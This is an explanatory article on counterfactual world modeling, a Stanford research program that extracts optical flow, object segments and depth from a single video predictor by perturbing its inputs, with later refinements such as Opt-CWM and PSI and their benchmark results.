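# Counterfactual world modeling, Daniel Yamins's program for unified machine vision

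## Why build one general vision model instead of many specialised ones?

Counterfactual world modeling (CWM) is a computer vision research program from Daniel Yamins's laboratory at Stanford University, which studies both machine vision and the brain. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), with Yamins as senior author, first proposed it in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*. They claim that one neural network can do the work of many separate vision systems after learning a single task: filling in the missing parts of frames from unannotated video. A user then estimates motion, object boundaries or depth by altering the network's input and comparing its predictions. Bear and colleagues propose CWM as a practical tool, especially for robots, and as a theory of how animals could acquire the same abilities.

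### Flow, segments and depth

In a short video of a kitchen table, a hand slides a mug to the left in front of a cereal box while the camera stays still. Optical flow is the displacement of each point in the image from one frame to the next. Every point on the mug shifts left by roughly the same number of pixels, while the flow on the box and the wall behind it is zero. Segmentation divides the image into regions that belong to distinct objects, so one region covers the mug, including its handle, and another covers the box. Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each point. For many purposes it is enough to know relative depth, here that the mug is nearer than the box and the box is nearer than the wall.

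These quantities depend on one another. The points on the mug share a flow because they belong to one object. If the camera moved sideways, the mug would shift further across the image than the wall, because it is closer.

Computer vision has mostly treated tasks such as optical flow and segmentation as separate problems. Classical methods for optical flow searched for the best match between pixels in neighbouring frames. The leading methods of 2023 were neural networks with special-purpose designs, trained on simulated video because a simulator can supply the true displacement of every point. For segmentation, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, cite SAM2, which depends on costly human annotations. Its training also leads it to group pixels largely by appearance, so it may segment a patch of texture that could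 never move by itself. Bear and colleagues wanted a different unit, the Spelke object, named after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. A Spelke object is a collection of physical stuff that moves together in everyday interactions, such as a mug and the design printed on it.

Some vision models estimate only depth. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, use two of them for comparison: MiDaS, which learned from labelled depth data, and MonoDepth2, which learned without depth labels. MonoDepth2 shows that a model trained without labels can still be specialised.

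Sharing most of a network across several tasks takes fewer resources than training a separate model for each. Researchers first pretrain the network on a broad task, then attach a task-specific head, an output module trained on labels for one task. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict one quantity from the features (internal activations) of the shared network, which is kept frozen. This overall approach is called representation learning. Stanford NeuroAI Lab's *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, a 2026 post that accompanies the paper of the same name, classifies DINO, JEPA and MAE as representation learning. These three families of vision model learn from unlabelled images or video, but they need supervised probes before they can perform a specific task.

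The lab objects to heads and probes partly because every new question requires paying for a new labelled dataset. Aw and colleagues add that a readout trained on sparse labels tends to overfit, fitting the labelled examples but failing on unfamiliar scenes. Bear and colleagues also doubt that separate modules would add up to an understanding of a scene. Nobody knows which intermediate quantities a robot needs, whether a better flow module would improve the segmentation module, or how to connect the modules.

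Specialised models have a good record. Bear and colleagues acknowledge that modern optical flow algorithms are often satisfactory, even on real videos that differ from their simulated training data. A robotics company that needs only optical flow has little reason to replace its specialised model. The argument for a general model is strongest when a machine needs many visual quantities at once, or when labels do not exist.

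### The argument from language models

Language processing once had a similar collection of separate systems. Large language models replaced many of them, and Bear and colleagues attribute that success to a single large network, pretrained to predict missing text, and a generic interface, the prompt, which turns any task into an input for that network. The prompt works because pretraining teaches the model to continue text, so when it receives a passage followed by a request for a summary, it continues with a summary. It does this zero-shot, meaning without training on labels or examples of that task.

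In 2023, vision had neither ingredient in a comparable form. Predicting future video frames remained largely unsolved, and it was unclear what a visual prompt would look like. A person can ask a language model to list the objects in a story, but it is much less obvious what picture to show a vision model to get the outline of a mug.

Several groups had already built "unified" vision models, among them Perceiver IO and Unified-IO. Bear and colleagues object that the tasks in these systems shared little beyond the main network. Each system needed some combination of labelled data for every task, a separate decoder (an output network) for each task, and language prompts, which require training on text paired with images. Labelling data for every task is an expense that a general model was meant to remove. With separate decoders, each new task still needs a new module. A language interface works,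 but it doesn't explain how a creature without language could do the same things.

Human infants learn within their first years which things are objects, how those things are arranged and where they might move. Other primates share some of these abilities. Neither group receives segmentation labels, and infants learn much of this before they can talk. Bear and colleagues conclude that a more powerful kind of unsupervised learning must be possible. They propose that one model, trained on unlabelled video and prompted with visual input, could achieve it. If the model worked, it might also explain how these abilities arise in animals.

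Infants show that some learning system can manage without labels, but not that it is a single general predictor, because evolution may have equipped the brain with specialised circuits. Aw and colleagues accept a version of this point. They suggest that the procedures for extracting flow or objects from a general predictor may correspond to hard-wired neural circuits, while the content is learned. On this view, the brain has one general model and inherited, task-specific procedures for using it.

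The comparison with language also has a weak point, because a language model needs less task-specific programming than CWM. Text on the web already contains questions with answers and articles with summaries, so a language model is trained on examples of many tasks it will later perform, and people can read its answers directly. Video contains no flow fields or object outlines. A network that predicts video outputs more video, so a programmer has to write the procedure that converts its predictions into a flow field or an outline. CWM is therefore zero-shot in the sense that it uses no labels or examples, but it still depends on human-written instructions for each task.

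### Why masked autoencoders did not settle the matter

The obvious way to copy the language recipe is masked prediction. Researchers divide each image or text into chunks, hide some of them, and train a network to predict the hidden chunks from the visible ones. In text the chunks are roughly words, and a language model is the special case where the hidden chunk is always the next word. In images the chunks are small squares of pixels called patches.

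Bear and colleagues describe the general scheme with a masking policy g, which picks the set g(x) of patches that stay visible in an input x. The predictor, Ψ, estimates all the other patches from these, and training reduces the error of its estimates. Changing g changes what the predictor has to infer, and therefore what it learns.

The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced, uses the simplest policy: it hides a fixed fraction p of the patches, chosen uniformly at random. The best value of p for learning useful features is about 0.75. If the policy hides much more than that, the network has too little to go on; if it hides much less, the network can fill the gaps without learning anything general. Video versions apply the same policy to every frame, or hide "tubes" of patches at the same position across several frames. (Bear and colleagues consider the name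 unfortunate, because an autoencoder reproduces its input, and an MAE predicts precisely the patches that are absent from its input.)

Masked autoencoders are easy to scale up, and the largest capture the shapes, textures and part arrangements of common objects. They transfer to new tasks about as well as more complicated unsupervised methods. But they can't be prompted to do a new task, and need further training on labelled data for each one. In 2023, supervised systems with specialised designs still held the best results on most vision problems.

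Bear and colleagues argue that a word constrains its surroundings far more than an image patch does. The word "rhino" sharply narrows the text likely to follow, while a small square of grey skin reveals very little about which animal is pictured, how far away it is or which way it is walking. A few words are therefore a usable prompt, but an MAE needs something like 10% of an image before its completions become plausible. The 2026 model of Aw and colleagues divides a 256-by-256-pixel frame into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. On that grid, 10% is about a hundred patches, and a user would have to fill in all of them correctly before the network responded sensibly.

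They offer this as a hypothesis, and the contrast between words and patches is less sharp than the rhino example suggests. Many words, such as "the", carry little information, and useful text prompts often run to dozens of words. The practical difference may lie as much in what users can do, since typing fifty informative words is far easier than painting a hundred consistent patches. Either way, the solution is to make each patch carry more information. Over about a quarter of a second, a scene changes mainly because a few objects move in a few simple ways, so a handful of patches could in principle specify the whole change. CWM takes advantage of this with temporally-factored masking, in which the network sees all of an earlier frame and only a few patches of a later one.

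### The biological motive

Yamins's interest in this problem comes partly from neuroscience. In *How the Vision System Might Have Arisen*, the abstract of a talk at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, Yamins lists things that humans and probably many animals can extract from a scene, such as contours, optical flow, the observer's own motion, depth, surface orientation, segments, three-dimensional shape and materials. Yamins asks where these concepts come from, given that no organism receives detailed supervision for any of them, and proposes CWM as the answer. In CWM, a predictor learns from raw visual experience, and simple interventions on its input bring out the concepts one by one. The same abstract accompanies a September 2024 recording titled *Climbing the Ladder of Causation Toward Mid-Level Vision*.

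The question matters particularly in Yamins's laboratory because his earlier networks, trained on labelled object categories, were among the best predictors of neural responses in higher visual cortex. Bear and colleagues regard such networks as partly accurate models of adult vision but implausible accounts of how vision develops. Infants do not learn from a million captioned photographs, so a network trained this way can resemble the mature brain without having learned as an animal could.

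The same caution applies to evidence in favour of predictive models. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, compared many image and video networks with human perception and with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region that represents objects. Among the video models, predictive world models best matched the recordings, and they also performed well when Kar disrupted a scene's appearance but preserved its motion. However, no model reproduced the way the cortex's response begins by encoding appearance and then shifts towards encoding motion independently of appearance. The result makes prediction a promising ingredient in a theory of primate vision, but it cannot show that monkeys learn to see by prediction.

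In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask whether their successor to CWM has anything to do with human neuroscience or cognition, and answer, "Frankly, we don't know yet." They are carrying on because of a principle they call contravariance, which holds that the harder the problems a model must solve, the fewer mechanisms can solve them, and the more likely engineers and evolution are to arrive at similar ones. Aw and colleagues have since studied the developmental question directly by training a model on video from cameras worn by young children.

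### From probing to prompting

Kotar and colleagues also restated the case for a general model as a move from probing to prompting. Probing takes less labour than training a whole network with labels, but it still needs a supervised module for each question. Prompting, as they define it, requires one model trained broadly enough to answer most questions of interest, and one format for posing all of them at run time. They see language processing as having made this move between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they present CWM as the start of a similar move in vision.

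The 2023 paper dealt mainly with extracting information from a scene. In the restatement, Kotar and colleagues also want the same interface to control what the model generates. They argue that researchers build separate models to analyse and produce images because they lack such an interface. Stanford NeuroAI Lab's *Releasing PSIv0.5*, a 2026 post about a later model, gives an example of one network handling two kinds of request. If a user supplies an image and asks for motion, the network predicts how the scene may move. If the user also supplies a motion, it predicts the next frame. The requests differ only in which pieces the user provides and which the network predicts.

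The lab's standard example of why prompts should be visual is a robot. Before pushing a stack of plates, a robot needs to predict which plates will move, and the exact point and direction of a push are easier to show than to describe. The lab's post illustrates the shortcomings of language prompts with GPT-4V, which could not reliably predict the effect of a force drawn on a photograph. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026, but a push is still easier to specify precisely with an image than with words.

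Kotar and colleagues give a practical reason and a deeper one for leaving out language, even though it makes a good interface. The practical reason is that the text available at scale doesn't adequately describe many fine-grained problems of physical action. Captions rarely record how far a lid turned or where a finger pressed. The deeper reason is that text offers the model a shortcut. A caption saying that a man is about to jump reveals much of the next frame, so a network that can rely on captions has less need to infer the jump from his bent knees. Without text, the network faces the same problem as infants and other primates, and Kotar and colleagues expected it to learn a stronger representation of the scene. One could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with captions and one without, and comparing what they learn about motion.

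They planned to exclude language only until they had established flow, depth, segments and other visual quantities, and then to add it as another means of control. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Ψ-0.6*, where they taught language to a model already pretrained on video.

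## How does one predictor yield flow, segments and depth?

### Training on two frames

CWM trains its predictor, Ψ, on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart. The network receives every patch of the first frame and about 1% of the patches of the second, and predicts the rest. This scheme is called temporally-factored masking. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a version on frames of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each frame therefore has 784 patches, and the network receives about eight from the second frame.

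In the video of the mug, the first frame shows the mug's colour and shape, but not how far the hand is about to push it. If one of the eight visible patches of the second frame shows a bit of handle eight pixels to the left of its old position, the network can redraw the whole mug eight pixels to the left. Many such pairs of frames should teach it to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the few visible patches of the second. Bear and colleagues add that this argument holds only if the network learns a general solution at all.

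Write x_t for the first frame, z for the visible patches of the second, and x_t ⊕ z for the two together. The prediction is x̂_{t+1} = Ψ(x_t ⊕ z), and training minimises the average of

‖x̂_{t+1}[i] − x_{t+1}[i]‖²

over the hidden patches i, over random choices of z and over all the frame pairs in the training set. A squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes, so the prediction turns blurry wherever z leaves the motion open, a fault that later models addressed.

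Bear and colleagues checked what the patches contribute by revealing them one at a time. In a clip of a horse and rider, revealing the first patch, which contained a little background, shifted the predicted background to match the camera's movement. The second patch fixed the position of the horse and rider, and later ones adjusted details such as the legs. Appearance hardly changed, except to become sharper. These are selected examples, but they fit the claim that the patches mainly convey motion.

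The asymmetry between the frames matters more than the figure of 1%. Bear and colleagues reasoned that hiding more of the second frame packs more information about motion into each visible patch. Venkatesh and colleagues hid only 90%, which leaves about 78 patches visible. In predicting whether two simulated objects would touch, their model was 75.4% accurate with 90% hidden and 72.5% accurate with 99% hidden. That test used a probe, so it measures promptability only indirectly. They also trained a control model with the same patch size and number of frames, but with "tubes" of hidden patches running through the clip. On images with simulated motion, the control scored 166.3 on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images depart statistically from real ones, while CWM scored 25.4.

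### Keypoints

Revealing a patch on the mug's handle shows where the mug went, whereas revealing a patch of blank wall shows little beyond whether the camera moved. Bear and colleagues define keypoints as the second-frame patches that, when revealed, most reduce the prediction error on the rest of the frame.

Finding the exact best set is impractical because there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five patches from 784, so the researchers add one keypoint at a time. At each step, Venkatesh and colleagues take the four hidden patches with the largest prediction error, reveal each in turn, and keep the one that lowers the total error most. Measuring the error requires the real second frame, so Bear and colleagues also trained a network to guess from a single image which patches would be keypoints if the image belonged to a video.

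Keypoints depend only on which patches the predictor receives, but estimating flow, segments and depth also requires changing the input's content.

### Perturb, compare, aggregate

Aw and colleagues describe these readouts as one three-step procedure. A program perturbs the input slightly, compares the predictor's output with a reference, and aggregates the difference into the quantity of interest. Only these three steps vary from task to task, with the network's weights held fixed.

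For optical flow, the change is a tracer, a small mark at some point i of the first frame. The program runs the predictor twice with the same visible patches z from the real second frame, once on the original first frame and once on the marked one:

clean prediction: x̂_{t+1} = Ψ(x_t ⊕ z)

perturbed prediction: x̂ⁱ_{t+1} = Ψ((x_t + δ_i) ⊕ z)

The method subtracts the clean prediction from the perturbed one and takes the absolute value at each pixel. Whatever the two predictions share cancels, leaving the tracer in its new position. The flow at i is the displacement from i to the peak of this difference.

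Here is an illustration with invented values. The mug has slid eight pixels to the left, and the program brightens one pixel of it, at column 120 of the first frame, by 50 units. Along the same row, the two predictions of the second frame might look like this:

| Column | 110 | 111 | 112 | 113 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 90 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Perturbed prediction | 91 | 98 | 128 | 101 | 93 |
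| Difference | 1 | 7 | 38 | 9 | 2 |

The peak is at column 112, so the horizontal flow is 112 − 120 = −8, or eight pixels to the left. A real search also covers every row. The response, 38, is about three quarters of the 50 units that went in, which suggests that the tracer is still present in the second frame. If the tracer instead goes on the part of the cereal box that the mug is about to cover, it should vanish from the second frame, and the largest difference might be only 2. A response this weak indicates occlusion, so the same procedure estimates both motion and occlusion.

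Tracers also help with plain surfaces. In the middle of a smooth white mug, a method that matches pixels between frames has little to distinguish one point from another. The tracer gives a point there a distinctive appearance, and the predictor can infer its motion from the rest of the mug.

In one of the two failures that Bear and colleagues describe, a visible patch happens to cover the place where the tracer should land, so the tracer disappears although the surface is still in view. A random choice of patches covers any given place about 1% of the time when eight of 784 are visible, and about 10% of the time when 78 are. The remedy is to repeat the procedure with different patches, discard the runs with weak responses and average the rest. If every choice gives a weak response, it is more likely that the surface was occluded or moved out of frame.

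The tracer may also look unnatural if it is too strong to pass for part of the surface. If it is too faint, the predictor may fail to detect it or move it accurately. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar and colleagues add that the predictor may treat the tracer as dirt on the camera lens. The tracer then stays in place in the prediction, so the measured flow is zero even though the object is moving. They consider this uncommon in practice, and later work optimised the tracers to avoid it.

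### Flow as a derivative

Shrinking the tracer towards nothing keeps the input close to a natural image. The response shrinks too, so Bear and colleagues divide it by the size of the tracer:

lim_{δ→0} |x̂ⁱ_{t+1} − x̂_{t+1}| / |δ_i|

This limit is a derivative of Ψ. The 38 units out for 50 in, or 0.76, is a rough, finite version of it.

The Jacobian of Ψ collects these derivatives for all pairs of points. Its entry J(i, j, k, l) gives the change in the prediction at (k, l) in the second frame for a tiny change at (i, j) in the first. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the full array would have about 2.5 billion entries for brightness alone. Standard automatic differentiation software can compute many of these entries in parallel, which is faster than placing tracers one by one.

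To read off the flow, the program takes each second-frame point and finds the first-frame point to which it is most sensitive:

flow(k, l) = (k, l) − argmax_{(i, j)} J(i, j, k, l)

In the illustration, column 112 of the second frame responds most to column 120 of the first, which again gives a flow of −8. Because this search starts from the second frame, it detects newly uncovered surfaces. When the mug slides left, it uncovers a strip of the cereal box on its right. No point in the first frame corresponds to that strip, so the strip's derivatives are all close to zero and its flow is undefined.

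### Segments from simulated motion

Shared motion defines a Spelke object, but finding objects by watching what moves is difficult in real video. The camera may move, several things may move at once, and a dog can wag its tail while the rest of it stays still. Objects at rest also need outlines. Work by Spelke and others suggests that infants at first group only elements they see moving together. They are almost a year old before they expect that two stationary toys, one resting on the other, can move separately.

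To segment a still image, Bear and colleagues simulate motion. The program copies one patch of the image, say from a mug, into an otherwise blank second frame, a short distance from its original position. The predictor then completes that frame. If it has learned that mugs are rigid, the handle, the rim and the printed design all move with the patch. The program computes the flow between the original image and the prediction, and the points that moved form the segment.

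Venkatesh and colleagues shift the patch by a random distance of up to a fifth of the image size, repeat this with four different motions, average the strength of the resulting flow, and keep the points where the average exceeds 0.5. Over three rounds of refinement, they add one moving patch from inside the tentative segment and one stationary patch from outside it. They compute the flow with RAFT, a specialised network, because it is faster than CWM's own flow readout.

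The stationary patches help with ambiguous motion. When a saucer moves, the cup on it normally moves too, so a prompt that shifts only the saucer may return both as one object. Bear and colleagues point out that the more accurately the predictor Ψ models what happens to cups on moving saucers, the more firmly it will join the two. Copying a patch of the cup into the second frame without shifting it specifies that the cup stays where it is.

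A single moved patch could also result from camera motion, in which case the whole scene shifts and the segment covers everything. To prevent this, the researchers use a second predictor, Ψ^H, which also takes the camera's motion as input. Setting that motion to zero nearly always confines the flow to objects.

Two points can belong together more or less strongly. A person's hand, for example, moves with the arm in some scenes and alone in others. Bear and colleagues define an affinity between two points, which they estimate by simulating many motions and correlating the flow at the two points. The flow should correlate strongly between the handle and body of a mug, and much less between the mug and the box behind it. In the limit of tiny motions, the affinity is also the derivative of flow at point j with respect to a change at point i of the second frame. Flow is itself a derivative of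 Ψ, so segmentation chains two derivatives.

### Depth from a simulated step sideways

When the observer moves sideways, near things shift more than far things, and the depth readout uses this difference. If the observer moves by ρ and a point shifts through an angle α, the point's depth is ρ / tan α. For small angles this is close to ρ / α, so depth is roughly inversely proportional to the shift.

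The program gives Ψ^H a single image and a small sideways camera movement, with no patches from a second frame. The predictor generates the view from the new position, and the program computes the flow between the two views and inverts it:

relative depth = 1 / flow

Suppose, again with invented values, that the simulated step shifts the mug by 12 pixels, the cereal box by 6 and the wall by 3. The reciprocals are 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3, so the box is twice as far away as the mug, and the wall four times as far. A larger step would increase all three shifts but leave these ratios almost unchanged, so the result is relative depth, not a distance in metres. Small flow errors also affect distant surfaces more. If the flow estimate is one pixel too low for each object, the mug's estimated depth rises by 9% and the wall's by 50%. Bear and colleagues found that the external flow estimator they used here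 worked better when the simulated movement shifted things by more than one pixel.

Training Ψ^H requires information about how the camera moved. Some cameras record this with motion sensors, but only about a tenth of the video in Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings, had usable sensor data. Bear and colleagues trained a small network on that tenth to estimate the sensor readings from pairs of frames, and used its estimates for the remaining video. Nobody annotated depth or camera motion by hand, but the method still uses a measured signal in addition to video, which weakens the claim that unlabelled video is sufficient. This is less of a problem for the method as a theory of animal vision, since animals sense their own head movements through the inner ear.

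An animal can also get a second view by moving its head or using its other eye, so it is not obvious why it would simulate the movement. Bear and colleagues speculate that simulation helps because real scenes change while the head moves and the spacing of the eyes does not suit every distance. In their tests, Aw and colleagues used a simpler method and computed flow between the two images of a real stereo pair. Because the second view is real, the predictor only has to match points between the views.

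### Are the prompts counterfactuals?

Bear and colleagues call any altered input a counterfactual. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word more narrowly, for the top rung of a "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is association, such as noticing that mugs tend to move when hands touch them. The middle rung is intervention, such as predicting what will happen if someone pushes a mug. A counterfactual question is about how something that already happened would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a mug that slid off the table would have stayed on if the push had been gentler.

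*Climbing the Ladder of Causation with Counterfactual World Modeling* (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) places CWM on all three rungs of the causal ladder. It assigns masked prediction to association, because the model learns which patches go together, and assigns patch editing to intervention. It places readouts on the top rung, counterfactuals, because they compare the result of an edit with a real frame or an unedited prediction.

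A comparison alone is not enough for the top rung. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the usual three steps: infer the hidden circumstances of what actually happened, change one thing, and predict again with those circumstances fixed. If a model predicts the result of a different robot grasp but also changes the object's mass or friction, its prediction is for a different world. The 2024 mapping leaves out the first step.

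By 2025 the laboratory had narrowed its claim. Kotar and colleagues accept the flow tracer as "truly counterfactual", because the visible patches of the second frame show how things really moved. They call segmentation from a single image "not actually counterfactual", because it compares several hypotheticals, each of which remains uncertain. For example, a laptop on a table looks movable, but the image can't show whether somebody has glued it down. They call the depth prompt a viewpoint hypothetical, which puts it in the same class. They also replace Pearl's sharp distinction between observing a value and setting it with a spectrum of interventions. Aw and colleagues write more cautiously of "approximate causal inference".

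A proof in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the boundary more exact, though the paper notes that it uses the term in a different sense from CWM. In its example, a boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The paper proves that records of what happened cannot on their own show where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current, however many records there are and however good the model is.

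An example from the paper shows why. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose action a produces U. In one possible world, action b also produces U; in another, it produces 1 − U. The outcomes of b are evenly spread in both worlds, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Yet if a has just produced 0.2, b would have produced 0.2 in the first world and 0.8 in the second. The data don't show which outcome of b goes with which outcome of a, because nobody ever observes both in the same event.

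This result poses little problem for the flow readout. There, the hidden circumstance is how the mug moved, and both predictions receive the same visible patches. If those patches determine the motion, each input has only one possible outcome, so there are no alternative outcomes to pair up, and the paper exempts deterministic dynamics. If the patches leave the motion partly uncertain, the program subtracts one average over possible motions from another, and the tracer's response may spread out or split. Even when the exemption applies, the readout is correct only if the predictor treats an artificial mark as part of the mug.

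The proof does not invalidate segmentation either, because segmentation depends only on what usually moves together. Factual data can reveal the average effects of actions if the data cover the relevant cases and no hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome. Ordinary video does not guarantee the second condition. As Kotar and colleagues explain, the model treats every patch in a prompt as observed evidence, including the patches that a user has moved. A shifted patch of wall is good evidence that the camera moved, which would explain why the whole scene sometimes slides. This hardly matters for grouping the parts of a mug, which move together whatever started the motion, but it matters more for predicting the effect of a robot's own push.

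The proof shows that more video or a larger network cannot by itself answer individual counterfactual questions. If a mug slid ten centimetres across a damp table, for example, we cannot determine from ordinary footage where a harder push would have left it on the same damp patch. But if we also assume that the effects of the push and the hidden disturbance add together, the answer is the observed position plus the difference between the model's predictions for the two pushes.

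## How accurate were the first readouts, and what did later models change?

Bear and colleagues supported their 2023 proposal mainly with example images, which show that the readouts can work but not how often they fail or how they compare with specialised systems. Venkatesh and colleagues reported the first broad set of measurements in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

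### The Physion study

The researchers trained their predictor on Kinetics-400, a collection of real videos of human activities, and tested it on Physion, a benchmark of simulated scenes in which objects fall, roll and collide. Each scene has a red object and a yellow one. In the first task, the system watches the start of a clip and predicts whether the two will touch. In the second, it judges whether they have already touched.

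Venkatesh and colleagues froze the predictor and ran it on 5,600 clips for each task. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to turn the predictor's features and readouts into a yes or no answer to these questions, and tested it on 1,000 further clips. Because the answers come from this trained probe and not directly from the predictor, the scores are not zero-shot results.

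| System | Predicting contact (%) | Detecting contact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGNN, which receives true 3D particles | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| CWM, features and readouts | 75.9 | 89.1 |
| CWM, features only | 73.6 | 89.1 |
| VideoMAE, 304 million parameters | 73.6 | 86.1 |
| V-JEPA | 73.4 | 87.0 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4V | 52.9 | 54.7 |

On prediction, CWM came within half a point of SGNN, a simulator trained on Physion itself and given the exact positions of the particles that make up each object. With 1,000 test clips, the standard error of a score near 76% is about 1.3 points, so this difference is too small to show which model is more accurate. On detection, SGNN scored almost ten points higher. Exact positions nearly determine whether two surfaces have touched, whereas CWM has to judge this from pixels.

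The readouts improved CWM's score only on the prediction task. With features alone, CWM tied with VideoMAE, a video version of the masked autoencoder. Adding keypoints raised its score to 74.4%, flow to 75.5% and segments to 75.9%. Adding the readouts left its detection score at 89.1%, so they don't explain CWM's lead over the other video models on that task.

Venkatesh and colleagues also varied the training, using shorter runs. Hiding 90% of the last frame scored 75.4% on prediction, slightly better than hiding 85% (75.0%) or 95% (74.6%). It also beat hiding 99%. Hiding "tubes" of patches instead lowered the score by 2.2 points, and showing the model four earlier frames instead of two lowered it to 68.5%.

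Two other tests scored the readouts directly. On Spring, a flow benchmark made from an animated film, CWM's flow estimates were badly wrong at 46.8% of points, against 54.9% for a VideoMAE with the same patch size and number of frames. This error measure comes from the KITTI driving benchmark. The comparison did not include a specialised flow network.

To test segments, Venkatesh and colleagues used COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and trained a detector on the outlines that CWM produced. The detector reached an average precision of 8.2 out of 100, compared with 8.4 for CutLER, a leading method that needs no labels, and 4.3 for FreeSOLO, an older one. COCO's annotators outlined objects by category, whereas CWM defines a segment as whatever moves together. The two do not always match, so the test counts some segments as errors even though they fit CWM's definition.

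### Why the predictions blur

CWM's main defect is the blur that squared-error training causes when the motion is uncertain. Suppose a frame shows a raised hand that is equally likely to swing left or right. A certain pixel in the next frame will have a brightness of 200 if the hand goes left and 40 if it goes right. If the network guesses 200, its expected squared error is 12,800. If it guesses 120, the error is only 6,400, although neither future contains that shade of grey. In general, for an uncertain value y and a guess a,

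E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − a)²

The guess affects only the last term, which is zero when a is the mean of y. The mean of several sharp images is usually blurred.

Blur makes the tracer fainter at its destination and creates small differences between the two predictions where the tracer never went, according to Kim, Aw and colleagues (2025) in *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction*. Either effect can harm the flow readout by moving the peak to the wrong place.

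Segmentation should suffer more, because its prompt specifies less of the motion. If a program moves one patch of a person's hand, the hand might move alone or the whole person might step sideways. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* that CWM averaged such outcomes into a diffuse flow field, so it often merged neighbouring objects.

### Learning the tracer

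The first fix kept the squared-error predictor unchanged. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals*, Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues (2025) attributed the errors to the tracer, which had been a fixed mark, such as a red square, regardless of the surface beneath it. Their system, Opt-CWM, uses a small network to design a soft coloured spot for each point, based on the predictor's features for the surrounding patch.

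The difficulty is to train this small network without knowing the true flow. Stojanov and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. The small network places tracers at several points in the first frame, and the frozen predictor carries them into the second.
2. The program estimates the flow at each point. It replaces the usual search for a peak with a weighted average of positions, in which larger differences get more weight. A slight change in the tracer then changes the estimate slightly, which gradient-based training requires.
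3. A second predictor receives the first frame and these flow estimates, but no patches of the second frame, and tries to predict the second frame.
4. The error of that prediction adjusts both the second predictor and the small network.

The second predictor can learn where things went only from the flow estimates, so better tracers lead to lower error.

Stojanov and colleagues evaluated the result on TAP-Vid, a point-tracking benchmark. For its DAVIS portion, people marked the paths of points in 30 real videos, while its Kubric portion is simulated. In the main test, a system follows each point from its first appearance to the end of the video, often across long gaps between frames. The Average Jaccard score, from 0 to 100, combines how accurately the system locates points with how accurately it predicts whether they are visible.

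Opt-CWM scored 47.5 on DAVIS, compared with 15.0 for the original CWM and 43.4 for SEA-RAFT, a supervised flow network. Much of the rise came from running the readout more carefully, by averaging over several choices of visible patches and zooming in on the estimated position:

| Tracer | 256 pixels, one choice of patches, no zooming | 512 pixels, three choices, two rounds of zooming |
|---|---|---|
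| Red square | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Green square | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| Learned | 21.9 | 40.5 |

Using ten choices of patches and four rounds of zooming raised the learned tracer's score to 47.5. Under the better settings, painting the square green instead of red raised the score by nine points, which suggests how arbitrary the handmade tracer had been. Opt-CWM's advantage over supervised networks also depends on long gaps between frames. When the frames were always five apart, Opt-CWM scored 69.5 and SEA-RAFT scored 69.9.

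Opt-CWM is slow because it runs a large predictor repeatedly for every point. Stojanov and colleagues therefore used it to estimate the flow for only 1% of the pixels in each training pair, then trained a fast network with SEA-RAFT's design on those estimates, a technique called distillation. The fast network scored 44.1 on DAVIS, slightly above the supervised SEA-RAFT, but its average position error was 17.5 pixels, twice Opt-CWM's 8.7.

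### A distribution for every patch

The second repair replaced the predictor. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar and colleagues describe PSI, whose network takes any set X of known patches and a location p, and returns a probability for every possible content v:

Ψ(X, p) = {Pr[v | X, p] for every v}

In the hand example, such a network can assign half its probability to a bright pixel and half to a dark one. A program then samples one outcome, so each generated frame can be sharp, and the uncertainty shows up as differences between samples.

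Listing possible contents requires a finite vocabulary, so PSI uses a quantizer, a network that turns each patch into four discrete codes. The first code gives a coarse preview, and the other three add detail. These codes are PSI's tokens, like word pieces in a language model. Many image quantizers mix information from the whole picture into each code, so changing one code can alter a distant part of the image. PSI's encoder processes each patch separately, which keeps edits local.

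A language model reads text in a fixed order, but an image has no natural first patch. PSI therefore puts a pointer token before the codes of each patch to give its location, and training presents the patches in random order:

p₀, v₀, p₁, v₁, p₂, v₂, …

At run time, a user can give the model patches from anywhere, followed by a pointer to the location it should predict. CWM's input, the full first frame and a few patches of the second, is one example of such a sequence. The model can fill in the remaining patches one at a time, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account, or all at once. Predicting them all at once is faster but treats the patches as independent, so half of a hand may move left while the other half moves right.

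PSI's drawback is its size. It has 7 billion parameters, about eighty times as many as the CWM model in the Physion table. Kotar and colleagues trained it on 3 million video clips, or about 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Flow from probabilities

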